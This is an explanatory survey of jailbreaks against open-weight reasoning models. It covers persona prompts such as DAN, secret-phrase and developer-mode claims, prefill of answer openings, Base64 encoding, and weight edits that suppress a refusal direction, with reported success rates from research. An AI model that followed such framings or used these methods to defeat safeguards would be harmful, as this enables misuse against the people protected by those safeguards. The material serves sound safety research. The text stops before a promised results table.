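# Jailbreaking open-weight reasoning models with role framing, secret phrases and staged conversations

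## Refusals, roles and open weights: the background

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to answer a request it would refuse if the user asked plainly. The best-known kind takes no technical skill. The user tells the model to play a character without rules, claims to have a code word that turns the rules off, or writes out a conversation in which the model has already agreed. People were sharing such prompts within weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and they have since used them on open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the weights) anyone can download, run and alter. Many recent open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss models and GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, are also reasoning models, which write out intermediate reasoning (the reasoning trace or chain of thought) before they answer.

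### How a conversation reaches the model

A chat window shows separate messages, but the model receives them as a single stream of text. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, whose site distributes many open-weight models, explains that a chat model continues a sequence of tokens, or word fragments, like any other language model of its type. The conversation starts as a list of messages, each with a role and some content, and a program flattens the list into one string using a format called the chat template. The template adds a role tag to each message to show whether the text comes from the system, the user, the assistant (the model itself) or a tool such as a search engine. The system message usually comes first and contains the product developer's standing instructions.

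A language model's design does not force it to respect these tags. *Templates for Chat Models*, an older Hugging Face guide, states that models "do not intrinsically have special handling for roles". The tags get their meaning from training, and developers choose different ones. For example, two chat models built on the same base model, Mistral-7B, mark the user's turn differently, and either would perform far worse with the other's markers.

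The template usually ends with a tag that opens the assistant's message. Without that tag, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying. Because the model continues whichever message is open, whoever runs it can also write the first words of the answer and let the model continue from there. This is called prefill. Programmers use it for routine tasks, such as making an answer start as valid JSON, a common data format. Hugging Face's software also lets them prefill the reasoning of a reasoning model.

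Reasoning traces are part of the same stream. OpenAI (2025), in its guide to the "harmony" format of the gpt-oss models, defines five roles (system, developer, user, assistant and tool) and gives assistant messages three channels. If a user asks what 2 + 2 is, the model first writes a short message in the analysis channel noting that this is simple arithmetic, then gives the answer in a separate message in the final channel. The commentary channel is mostly used for tool calls. Once an answer is complete, the software should normally drop the old reasoning before the next turn. OpenAI did not train the reasoning to the same safety standards as the final answer, and advises developers not to show it to users.

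In the harmony format, the text that most people call the system prompt goes in the developer message, while the system message holds things like the date and the reasoning effort level.

### Where refusals come from

After its initial training on a huge body of text, a model will continue a harmful request about as readily as a harmless one. Developers then train it to refuse, broadly in two stages. First, they show the model example conversations in which harmful requests are refused, and adjust the weights to make those refusals more likely. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a grader scores them, and the training favours the kind that scored well. The grader may be a reward model fitted to human ratings, or another language model that applies a written policy. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes a tension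 in this process: training a model to follow instructions can make it more likely to obey malicious ones, while safety training often makes it refuse harmless ones.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company trained the gpt-oss models with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. It also filtered some hazardous material out of the original training text, so the models should have less hazardous knowledge to withhold on certain topics.

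*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an early sense of how much the later training matters. It tested six models of the time on questions that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited. Dolly, an open model without reinforcement learning from human feedback, answered 86% of them with no jailbreak. The other five answered between 41% and 60% on average. These rates are high partly because the set included requests for legal opinions and political lobbying, which the models answered much more readily than requests for help with crime. Vicuna, one of the five, had no such reinforcement learning either, but its makers had fine-tuned it on the output of a model trained that way, and it acquired some of that model's resistance.

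### The instruction hierarchy

Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests no matter who makes them. The instruction hierarchy determines which instruction a model should follow when two conflict. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in 2024, ranking system messages above user messages and user messages above tool outputs. OpenAI later added developer messages between system and user messages. In an example from Guo and colleagues, the system message forbids the model to reveal a PIN and the user asks for it, so the model should refuse. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) gives an example closer to everyday products, in which a system instruction says to avoid content about real public figures and a user asks for a homework essay on Taylor Swift. Few people would call that essay harmful, but the model should still decline because the deployer's rule ranks higher.

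Guo and colleagues also state the rule formally. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and go down the roles from the most trusted to the least. The instructions of role number i pick out a set Cᵢ of acceptable responses. Then:

- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if at least one response satisfies both;
- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

In the PIN case, the system message allows only responses without the PIN, and the user demands one with it. No response satisfies both, so the formula discards the user's demand. If the user had asked for a poem about the weather, many responses would have satisfied both messages, and the model should have written the poem. Taken literally, the formula would discard a user's whole message because one part of it caused a conflict. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) avoids this by defining an instruction as the smallest unit of command, so one message can contain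 several instructions.

Models have to learn the hierarchy too. For gpt-oss, OpenAI collected examples of conflicting messages and trained the models on answers that followed the higher-ranking message. Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning on GPT-5-Mini, a closed model. A second model wrote the conflicting low-priority message, tested it on the model being trained and revised it. A short Python program then checked whether the final answer followed the higher-priority instruction. They left jailbreaks out of the training tasks because such a program cannot grade them. Even so, after training, the share of unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7% when the system message contained a safety policy.

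Open-weight models differ widely in how often they follow the system message when the user's message conflicts with it. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them on 41 pairs of harmless but incompatible instructions, such as "answer in JSON" and "answer in plain prose", with one in the system message and the other in the user's. The models sided with the system message anywhere from 10% to 96% of the time. Difficulty does not explain the spread, because every model followed the same instructions at least 94% of the time when nothing conflicted with them. Three of the eight sided with the system message less often than their behaviour with both instructions in the user's message would predict. For another, Gemma-3-27B, the system message made almost no difference, probably because its chat template has no separate system role and pastes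 the system text into the user's turn. All the conflicts concerned format, wording and style, so the figures may not apply to safety rules.

A model can be good at refusing harmful requests but worse at following the instruction hierarchy. OpenAI found that the gpt-oss models resist known jailbreaks about as well as its closed model o4-mini, but are generally worse at stopping users from overriding system messages. A company that adds its own prohibition to the system message of such a model should probably expect users to get around it more easily than the refusals the model learned in training.

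### What counts as a jailbreak

The word "jailbreak" comes from software, where it means breaking through a device's restrictions to gain privileges its maker withheld. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classes a jailbreak as a "direct prompting attack" (one where the attacker is the system's main user) meant to get round restrictions on the model's output.

The definition at the head of this section requires that the model would have refused the plain request. Shen and colleagues also asked the models every question without a jailbreak, and for some topics the plain version worked better. GPT-3.5 wrote campaign emails when asked plainly but refused when they added a persona prompt. Without such a control, researchers will count answers the model would have given anyway as jailbreak successes.

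The term "prompt injection" overlaps with "jailbreak". NIST uses the term *direct* prompt injection when a user's text overrides the application's instructions, which includes many jailbreaks. In *indirect* prompt injection, the user is usually the victim rather than the attacker, who plants instructions in a web page, an email or some other source that the model will read on the user's behalf. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* uses the rank of the conflicting instructions to distinguish jailbreaks, in which a user's instruction is meant to override the system's, from injection through tools, in which a tool's output is meant to override the user's.

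Refusals can also be removed by changing the model's weights, either through fine-tuning on suitable examples or through abliteration, an edit to the weights that stops the model refusing. The altered model then answers the plain question without any clever wording.

Among attacks that work by wording, three forms recur:

- Role framing tells the model to answer as a character or within a scenario.
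- A secret-phrase prompt claims that a code word, a test mode or special authority lifts the model's limits; *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) files such claims under "privilege escalation".
- A staged conversation uses invented or gradually steered dialogue to make compliance look like the natural next step.

### Persona prompts, 2022 to 2023

The most famous early jailbreak, "Do Anything Now" or DAN, uses role framing. The user tells ChatGPT to become a character not bound by OpenAI's rules, and the prompt repeats many times that the rules don't apply. Shen and colleagues found their earliest example on a Reddit forum for sharing prompts, dated 8 January 2023. The type may well be older, since their collection has fewer than ten jailbreak prompts from December 2022. By 9 February, variants had spread to other forums and to Discord, a group-chat service.

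By then a second family of prompts had appeared, built on the claim that ChatGPT was running in a "developer mode". These prompts averaged 934 tokens, against 426 for the DAN family, and combined several tactics. Jailbreak prompts often combined tactics. In *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) sorted 78 prompts from a website that collected them. They found some form of pretending in 97% and a claim of raised privilege in 18%; some prompts did both. Their scheme has no separate type for staged conversations, although it includes requests to continue a text. Research on attacks that steer a model over several turns came somewhat later.

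Amateurs did most of this. Shen and colleagues gathered 1,405 jailbreak prompts from December 2022 to December 2023, and 79% of the accounts behind them had shared only one. But 28 accounts kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. Most of the prompts resembled ordinary requests for games and stories, which made them hard to filter by topic.

Five of the prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The most effective prompts were written for ChatGPT but worked about as well on the small open models ChatGLM, Dolly and Vicuna. OpenAI responded with an update to ChatGPT on 6 November 2023, after which about 71% of the prompts Shen and colleagues retested succeeded less than 10% of the time, though rewording them restored much of their effect.

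### Three levels of access

What an attacker can try depends on which parts of the text stream, or of the model, they control.

*Chat-box access* means being able to type user messages and nothing else. Customers of a shop's support bot and users of a chat app have this kind of access. They can pretend, claim authority or invent a past conversation, but everything they type arrives under the user's role tag unless the product's developers handle its template carelessly.

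*Developer access* adds the system message and, in many set-ups, prefill. Programmers who build on a hosted model have at least part of this access. OpenAI notes that companies that host gpt-oss can let developers attach their own message to every end user's prompt, which could let a developer bypass the model's guardrails. Hosting companies decide whether to accept prefill, but it is a standard option in the software for people who run the model themselves.

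*Weight access* means holding a copy of the model, and it includes the other two kinds of access. The holder writes every part of the stream, including role tags and reasoning, and can also retrain or edit the model. NIST calls this capability "model control" and also applies the term to customers of public fine-tuning services, who can alter a model without holding its weights. Everyone has weight access to an open-weight model in principle, but hardware limits who can use it in practice. The smaller gpt-oss model runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many home computers have, and the larger one needs a single 80-gigabyte data-centre chip. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, ran GLM-5.2 on cloud servers with top-class chips. Most people who use a model of that size presumably reach it through someone else's service, with chat-box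 or developer access.

### Why prompts matter when the weights are open

An obvious objection to studying prompt-based jailbreaks on open-weight models is that someone who holds the weights can remove the refusals outright, and so doesn't need a story about a secret test mode. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) acknowledges that people who host a model themselves can get round its safeguards, however well it resists prompts. CAISI therefore treats its prompt tests as a lower bound on how easy misuse is. A good score on such tests is little evidence of how well the model would resist a determined attacker with some skill and a copy of the weights.

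But the person typing often has no copy of the model to alter. If a company builds a homework helper on an open-weight model, its pupils have only a chat box, so they must get past the refusals with words alone. The helper is protected by the refusals that came with the model and whatever safeguards the company added. Closed models usually come with more safeguards. CAISI tested the American models in their public configuration, including separate classifiers for dangerous topics where the developer had set them up, but ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers. OpenAI says that some developers will need extra safeguards to match the protections in its own products. A small company that doesn't add any is relying on the model's refusal training.

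Developers also can't repair open-weight models after release the way they can hosted ones. When OpenAI changed ChatGPT in November 2023, the change reached people using the DAN prompts whether or not they wanted it. OpenAI says that once the gpt-oss weights are released, it can neither add mitigations to them nor revoke access. Z.ai is in the same position with GLM-5.2. A developer can publish a more robust version, and the operator of a product can fine-tune its own copy against the jailbreaks it encounters, but a prompt that works on the original release will keep working wherever someone still runs that release without further protection.

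## Why refusal training leaves gaps

Most explanations of jailbreaks draw on two ideas from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023): competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. *Competing objectives* means that a model learns several goals in training, including following instructions and avoiding harm, and a prompt can bring them into conflict. *Mismatched generalisation* means that safety training covers a much narrower range of text than initial training, so the model may understand a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it in that form.

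### Testing the two ideas

To test competing objectives, Wei and colleagues took 32 harmful requests, drawn or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing, and told GPT-4 to begin each answer with an enthusiastic phrase that is rarely followed by a refusal in ordinary text. GPT-4 complied with 22% of the requests, compared with 6% when the required opening was "Hello!" and 3% when they asked plainly. It complied with 25% when given rules against using the usual vocabulary of refusal, and with none when those rules were reversed. Adding instructions alone did not have the same effect, so their content mattered. The samples are small, though, as 22% and 6% of 32 requests are seven and two. Anthropic's Claude v1.3 refused all 32 with either opening.

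To test mismatched generalisation, they used Base64, a standard encoding that makes text look like a string of random letters and digits. GPT-4 complied with 34% of the requests when both request and answer were in Base64. When only the request was encoded, it complied with 9%, so the unusual form of the answer must have contributed a good deal. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, complied with 3%, mostly because it couldn't read the encoding.

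Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models would not solve the problem and might make it worse, since each new ability brings new kinds of request for safety training to cover. Larger models would also still have competing objectives, because the conflict lies in what developers train the model to do. Their own results were more mixed, since the popular role-play prompts worked less well on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5 Turbo (75% against 97% for the most effective one).

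Training against one kind of attack didn't protect Claude v1.3 from others. Anthropic seems to have trained the model against harmful role play, and every role-play prompt in the test failed. The model even refused a harmless request presented as role play. But for each of the 32 harmful requests, at least one other attack worked.

Wei and colleagues could not inspect the internals of these closed models and called their confirmation indirect. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described competing objectives and mismatched generalisation as a prominent hypothesis, and the reasons for the failures as not well enough understood. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) reported support for mismatched generalisation in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*. They found that combining familiar tactics against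 gpt-oss-20b raised the success rate from 14.3% to 71.4%. The test covered only seven topics, so this was a rise from one topic to five, and competing objectives would also predict a rise.

### The first few words of an answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of 330 harmful requests. When they prefilled a refusal opening in the base version of the model, which had no safety training, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the wording. The same prefilling lowered the rate for Google's Gemma-7B base model from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%.

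Once a refusal had begun, the base models already continued it, because refusals in their training text usually continue that way. A model therefore needs to learn little more than the first few words of a refusal to look safe. Qi and colleagues call the result *shallow safety alignment*.

To test how far into an answer safety training affects a model's predictions, researchers fed harmful answers to the safety-trained and base versions of each model and compared their predictions at every token. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. It was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that, where the safety-trained version predicted nearly the same words as the base version.

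A changed opening has such a large effect because a model chooses each token in light of all the tokens before it. The probability of an answer y to a prompt x is a product:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Suppose, hypothetically, that a model starts its response without refusing 1% of the time, and gives a harmful answer in 60% of those cases. Its overall rate of harmful answers is 0.01 × 0.6, or 0.6%, which would look very good in a safety test. If a user supplies a non-refusing opening, the rate rises to 60%. In the actual experiment, prefilling more and more tokens of a harmful answer raised the safety-trained models' rate from near zero to over 50%. A user who can't prefill can still try to make a compliant opening more likely.

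Qi and colleagues trace the shortcut to the usual training methods. People who write example answers don't naturally write one that starts to help with a crime and then stops. Reinforcement learning rarely supplies such examples either, because it trains on the model's own answers. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never starts a harmful answer, so it gets almost no training in stopping partway through one.

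Shallowness also depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a staged form of safety training with standard direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Across three models, the average suppression of unsafe tokens between tokens 20 and 100 of an unsafe answer was 3.3 with the standard method and 9.0 with the staged one. The staged models also resisted prefill better.

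A model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, can also show that an answer is harmful well after its opening. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers inserted the tokens that normally open an assistant message into the middle of an answer. The activations at those tokens distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones, and did so more clearly the longer the harmful answer had run. Activations at the answer's own tokens distinguished them much less clearly. So the model has information that could be used to stop a harmful answer halfway, but ordinary refusal training doesn't seem to make much use of it.

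### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a pattern in the activations that goes with refusing. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each group at the same layer and token position, and subtracted:

r = (average for harmful instructions) − (average for harmless instructions)

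They did this at every layer and at each template token after the user's instruction. They used the difference that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions as the *refusal direction*.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers per token, but two are enough to show the measurement. Suppose two harmful requests produce the activations (2, 4) and (4, 6), and two harmless ones produce (−2, 1) and (0, 3). The averages are (3, 5) and (−1, 2), so r = (4, 3). This arrow has length 5, and dividing by 5 gives (0.8, 0.6). To see how strongly any prompt activates the direction, multiply its two numbers by 0.8 and 0.6 and add the results:

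- the harmful average scores 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 5.4;
- the harmless average scores 0.8 × (−1) + 0.6 × 2 = 0.4;
- a harmful request inside a jailbreak, with activations (−3, 5), scores 0.8 × (−3) + 0.6 × 5 = 0.6.

The jailbroken request scores almost as low as a harmless one. But its second number is still 5, the average for harmful requests, so the activations contain a trace of the harmful request that the score doesn't reflect.

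One can calculate a difference of averages for any two sets of prompts, so finding one proves little. Stronger evidence comes from Arditi and colleagues' interventions on 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Suppressing the direction while a model was running mostly stopped it from refusing harmful requests, and adding the direction made it refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

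Arditi and colleagues also examined one jailbreak, a meaningless string of characters appended to harmful requests, in the smallest model, Qwen 1.8B. The string lowered the refusal direction's activation to about the level seen with harmless requests, while random strings of the same length left it high. Some attention heads, which carry information between tokens, normally drew on the request and contributed to the refusal direction. With the string present, they drew on the string instead. This result covers only one string in one small model, and a story may work differently. The researchers add that they don't know what the direction represents. It could be "harm" or "danger" as easily as refusal.

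### Recognising harm without refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that harmfulness and refusal correspond to different directions in a model's activations. Here, saying that a model "recognises" harm means only that its activations differ consistently between harmful and harmless requests.

Zhao and colleagues noticed that a model refuses far fewer harmful requests without the template tokens that follow the user's instruction. They therefore compared the model's activations at the last token of the instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, just before the answer. When the model mistakenly answered a harmful request, its activations at the end of the instruction resembled those for other harmful requests, but by the end of the prompt they resembled those for harmless requests that it answered. Harmless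 requests that the model wrongly refused showed the opposite pattern.

To test causation, Zhao and colleagues added a question to harmless instructions, asking the model whether the instruction could cause harm and allowing it to answer only "Certainly" or "No". Strengthening the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but strengthening the refusal direction generally left it at "No", so they concluded that the latter had not changed the model's judgement of harm.

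That second result is weaker than it looks because "No" is also a typical refusal word. A reader raised this issue under the team's post, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. The researchers replied that the direction may work shallowly, by eliciting refusal words, and that without the two fixed answers the model might decline to reply. The test still separates the two directions, since strengthening them has opposite effects, but it is weaker evidence that the judgement of harm stays the same when the refusal direction changes.

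Zou and colleagues reported in 2023 that gibberish strings hardly alter a model's representation of harm, whereas Arditi and colleagues found that they heavily suppress the refusal direction. Both can be true if harm and refusal have different directions. Across the jailbreaks that Zhao and colleagues examined, the refusal signal was low overall, but the harm signal stayed high for some. Retraining a model to accept harmful requests also barely changed its harm signal. Chowdhury, Chang and Li found a similar pattern in role-play attacks, as *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) describes. But *HARC* (2026) reports that jailbreaks suppress both directions before the answer begins, so the harm signal doesn't always persist.

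*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports that in OLMo-3-7B, whose developer publishes versions from throughout training, the activations that distinguish moral from neutral text formed during initial training, while the refusal direction appeared almost entirely afterwards. The refusal direction's cosine similarity to its nearest equivalent in the base model was only 0.155, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. When Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of the activations between the requests in 42 matched pairs, refusal responded mainly to a narrow harm signal, while the model's moral judgements drew on much more information.

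Only OLMo-3 received the full version of this test. In a smaller comparison, gpt-oss-20b also relied on the harm signal, though its own reasoning could change whether it refused. Llama-3.1-8B relied on broader moral content, and the sample for Qwen2.5-7B was too small to tell.

### One mechanism or several

Many components of a model can contribute to the single refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues describe, so refusal needn't depend on any one component. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) looked for a single part of Qwen2.5-1.5B that does the refusing by switching off its 336 attention heads one at a time. Refusals didn't fall at all. Switching off more of the model did reduce refusals, but it produced gibberish for harmless requests too.

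Models also have more than one direction that controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found sets of up to five perpendicular directions in every model it tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Any mixture of these directions also controlled refusal.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three chat models. Some kinds concerned safety, and others covered requests that were too vague or beyond the model's abilities. The directions overlapped but were not the same, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. But strengthening any of them had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model phrased the refusal.

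Joad and colleagues learned more from suppressing directions than from strengthening them. When they suppressed the safety direction, safety refusals collapsed, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the vague or impossible requests. Their evidence against a single refusal direction is therefore strongest for refusals unrelated to harm. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) found a related split in Gemma-2-9B-IT between features that produce safety language and features that deflect questions about the model itself. When the researchers suppressed the safety features late in the model's processing, its refusals changed from "I cannot" to impersonal warnings about danger.

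For jailbreaks, what matters is whether refusal survives when one direction fails. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, argue that in current models it doesn't. They call such models *fail-open*, like a lock that opens when the power goes out. In four models, suppressing one direction was enough to make harmful answers to 200 harmful prompts far more common. Six quite different jailbreak methods all weakened that same direction, by up to 83% in cosine similarity. (In the two-number example above, the jailbreak lowers the cosine similarity from 0.93 to 0.10.)

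Coalson and Hong also showed that having several refusal directions doesn't by itself keep a model refusing when those directions are suppressed. They retrained Llama3-8B in two ways, and each version had ten identifiable refusal directions. In both versions, five of the ten could, on their own, make the model refuse a substantial share of harmless requests. When all ten were suppressed, one version gave harmful answers 97% of the time. The other, which had been trained to refuse without any of the directions found so far, did so 1% of the time. They propose this second kind of training, fail-closed alignment, as a remedy. Because that version still refused with all ten directions suppressed, something else in the model can also produce a refusal, possibly a mechanism that this way of measuring doesn't detect.

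Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, doubt that one account fits every jailbreak. Their method, LOCA, starts with a harmful request that the model refuses and a jailbroken version that it answers. A separate tool breaks the model's activations into interpretable features. LOCA then copies features from the refused request into the jailbroken one, changing a single feature at a single token each time, until the model refuses. After each copy, it recalculates which change would do most to restore the refusal.

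Kumar and Ahuja tried this on 50 jailbreak requests with chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. In the Llama model, an average of six changes restored the refusal, while older methods often failed to restore it even with 20. In the early layers, the changes that mattered were in the user's request, but in later layers almost all of them were in punctuation and template tokens. The later-layer result fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that refusal forms after the instruction ends.

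The result doesn't rule out a shared final step. Different jailbreaks could disturb different features early on and still weaken the same refusal direction later. LOCA also selects changes by their effect on the first token of the answer. That works well if refusals are shallow, but it gives little evidence about what would stop a harmful answer the model has already started.

### Telling the explanations apart

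Prefill attacks show why a weakened refusal signal and shallow alignment are separate explanations for jailbreaks. A language model processes text from left to right, so words prefilled at the start of the answer can't alter the activations at the end of the prompt. The refusal signal there must be as strong as it would be without the prefill, yet the model often complies. Shallow alignment predicts this result, but a weakened signal at the end of the prompt can't explain it. Shallow alignment doesn't explain why a role-play prompt leads to a compliant opening in the first place. Measurements taken before the first word of the answer are more useful for explaining that, because they show that the prompt has already weakened the refusal signal.

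Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation are hard to tell apart because most jailbreaks can fit either description. A persona prompt gives the model instructions that conflict with its safety training, and it may also be a kind of text that the training never covered. The model's internal harm signal offers a partial test. The signal should be weak if the model fails because it doesn't recognise an unfamiliar request as harmful, but stay strong if the model recognises the harm and follows the instructions anyway. The jailbreaks that left the signal strong in Zhao and colleagues' study therefore look more like competing objectives. But the link from harm to refusal might also fail to generalise to unfamiliar prompts, which would leave the signal strong too.

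Training experiments fit both explanations. If mismatched generalisation were the whole problem, developers would need to train on each new kind of jailbreak. Claude v1.3's success against only role-play jailbreaks fits that prediction. If conflicts between instructions matter, teaching a model which instruction takes priority should help even without jailbreaks in the training data. This is consistent with the drop in unsafe behaviour that Guo and colleagues saw in GPT-5-Mini. However, they measured the drop with a safety policy in the system message, which someone running an open-weight model can leave out.

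## Role framing: personas and scenarios

Developers could in principle train a model to decline all role framing, but users want role play, and some models are trained to do it well. People ask chat models to play a job interviewer, a shopkeeper in a French lesson or the villain of a novel. Companies also use role framing when they write a system message that gives a support bot a name and a cheerful manner.

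The standard assistant is itself a character. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes how initial training on a large body of text enables a model to play many characters, and how later training teaches it to play one in particular: a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant. Removing the ability to play characters would presumably damage the assistant as well.

Judging a prompt by its form also catches harmless requests, as when Claude v1.3 refused harmless role play. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, found the same problem in a classifier that reads a model's activations. When they trained it only on plain harmful and harmless prompts, it flagged every harmless prompt placed inside a jailbreak template, on both Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Adding such prompts to the training data fixed the problem on both models.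 On RWKV-6, which has a different architecture, a DAN-type persona had the opposite effect. The classifier flagged every harmful prompt in plain form but none inside the persona prompt.

### Taking a role-play prompt apart

A safe model therefore has to judge the request inside the story. Chowdhury and colleagues studied why the story so often interferes with that judgment. They took harmful requests from two public test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, and hand-wrote a harmless counterpart to each, keeping the topic, the grammatical form and the type of output. An invented example is a request for a way into a stranger's email account, paired with a request for a way back into one's own. They then put both requests into each of four role-play prompts they had written, which cast the model as a professional working on a security problem. The two prompts in a pair differ only in the request,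 so any difference in the model's activations must come from the request and not from the story.

The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B, which mostly ran with its reasoning turned off. When asked plainly, they refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the harmful requests, depending on the model and the test set. With role play, they refused between 0% and 10.4%, averaged over the four prompts. Qwen3-14B's refusal rate fell the most, from 99.4% to 0% on AdvBench.

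The figures in this first comparison are rough for two reasons. For three of the models, a keyword filter identified refusals, and it probably missed many. It flagged 52.7% of Gemma's answers to plain AdvBench requests as refusals, whereas a language-model judge flagged 98.8% in a separate run on about half of those requests. Also, for every model except Gemma, the plain prompts had a one-line system message that the role-play prompts lacked, which could explain some of the drop.

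A second experiment avoided both problems. Chowdhury and colleagues divided each role-play prompt into three parts:

- the persona, which says who the model is and what its assignment is;
- the scenario, which presents the request as part of the story;
- the closing instructions, which follow the request and set out the task, the rules and the form of the answer.

They tested all eight combinations of these parts on 257 AdvBench and 200 HarmBench requests, without changing the wording or order of the parts they kept. The table gives the results as percentages of answers, averaged over Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5, both test sets and the four prompts. "Other" covers answers that neither refuse nor give harmful help, such as safe discussion or off-topic text.

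| Parts present | Harmful help | Refusal | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 13.9 | 78.0 | 8.1 |
| Persona | 17.7 | 73.3 | 9.0 |
| Scenario | 19.3 | 64.0 | 16.7 |
| Closing instructions | 26.4 | 64.6 | 9.0 |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5 | 23.6 | 25.8 |
| Persona and closing instructions | 50.9 | 40.3 | 8.8 |
| Scenario and closing instructions | 65.8 | 23.7 | 10.5 |
| All three | 80.2 | 4.4 | 15.4 |

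The three parts have much more effect together than separately. Added alone to a plain request, the persona raises harmful help by 3.7 percentage points, the scenario by 5.4 and the closing instructions by 12.5. Those increases sum to about 22 points, but all three parts together raise it by 66. The closing instructions add 46.5 points when the scenario is already there. Testing the parts of a jailbreak one at a time would therefore miss most of their combined effect.

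The persona contributes the least on average, although people usually describe these attacks by their personas. The scenario and closing instructions reach 65.8% without a persona, and adding one raises that by 14.4 points. Much of the apparent role play in these prompts is a set of orders about what to produce and under which rules, which closely resembles Wei and colleagues' competing objectives.

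With Qwen3-14B included, adding the closing instructions to the scenario raises harmful help by 53.7 points (95% interval 51.9 to 55.4), and adding the persona to both raises it by a further 12.4 points (10.8 to 14.0). These intervals account for the choice of requests but not for mistakes by the judge, which marked 9,302 of the 58,496 answers as uncertain. Chowdhury and colleagues calculated the effects if all the uncertain and "other" labels were wrong in the least favourable way. The closing instructions would still add 17.9 points, but the persona could lower harmful help by as much as 26.5 points. Errors that one-sided are unlikely, but no humans have independently checked the labels, and the persona's smaller effect is less certain than that of the closing instructions.

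Fewer refusals don't always mean more harmful help. Combining the persona with the scenario gives almost the same refusal rate as combining the scenario with the closing instructions (23.6% and 23.7%), but the rates of harmful help differ by 15 points. The 13.9% rate of harmful help on plain requests comes mostly from HarmBench, where Qwen2.5 gave harmful help with 35.4% of requests. Those requests needed no jailbreak, so the rise from 13.9% to 80.2% measures the effect of the role play better than the 80.2% alone.

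### Where the signal weakens

Chowdhury and colleagues then looked for the change inside the models. They measured activations in two places: at the tokens of the request, and at the template tokens that open the assistant's answer. In each place they averaged the activations for the harmful requests and subtracted the average for the harmless counterparts. The result is a contrast, which captures how the model's activations separate the two kinds of request. Call the contrast r for plain requests and d for the same requests inside a role-play prompt. The projection score is the inner product of the two, divided by the squared length of the plain one:

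score = (d · r) / (r · r)

A score of 1 means that the contrast is as strong as before along its original direction, and 0 means that nothing remains along that direction. (The published formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator so that it can't be zero.)

For an example with two numbers, let r = (2, 0), which has a squared length of 4:

- if d = (1.8, 0.3), the score is (1.8 × 2 + 0.3 × 0) / 4 = 0.9;
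- if d = (0.5, 1), the score is (0.5 × 2 + 1 × 0) / 4 = 0.25.

The second contrast is about 1.12 long, more than half the length of r, so the activations still separate harmful requests from harmless ones, but mostly in a different direction. The score is the product of the contrast's length relative to r and its cosine similarity with r, here 0.56 × 0.45, so it can fall because the contrast shrinks, because it turns away from r, or both.

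The researchers calculated scores separately for two groups of requests: those that the model refused when plain but not under role play, and those that it refused both times. These are the AdvBench results for Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5, averaged over the last quarter of each model's layers:

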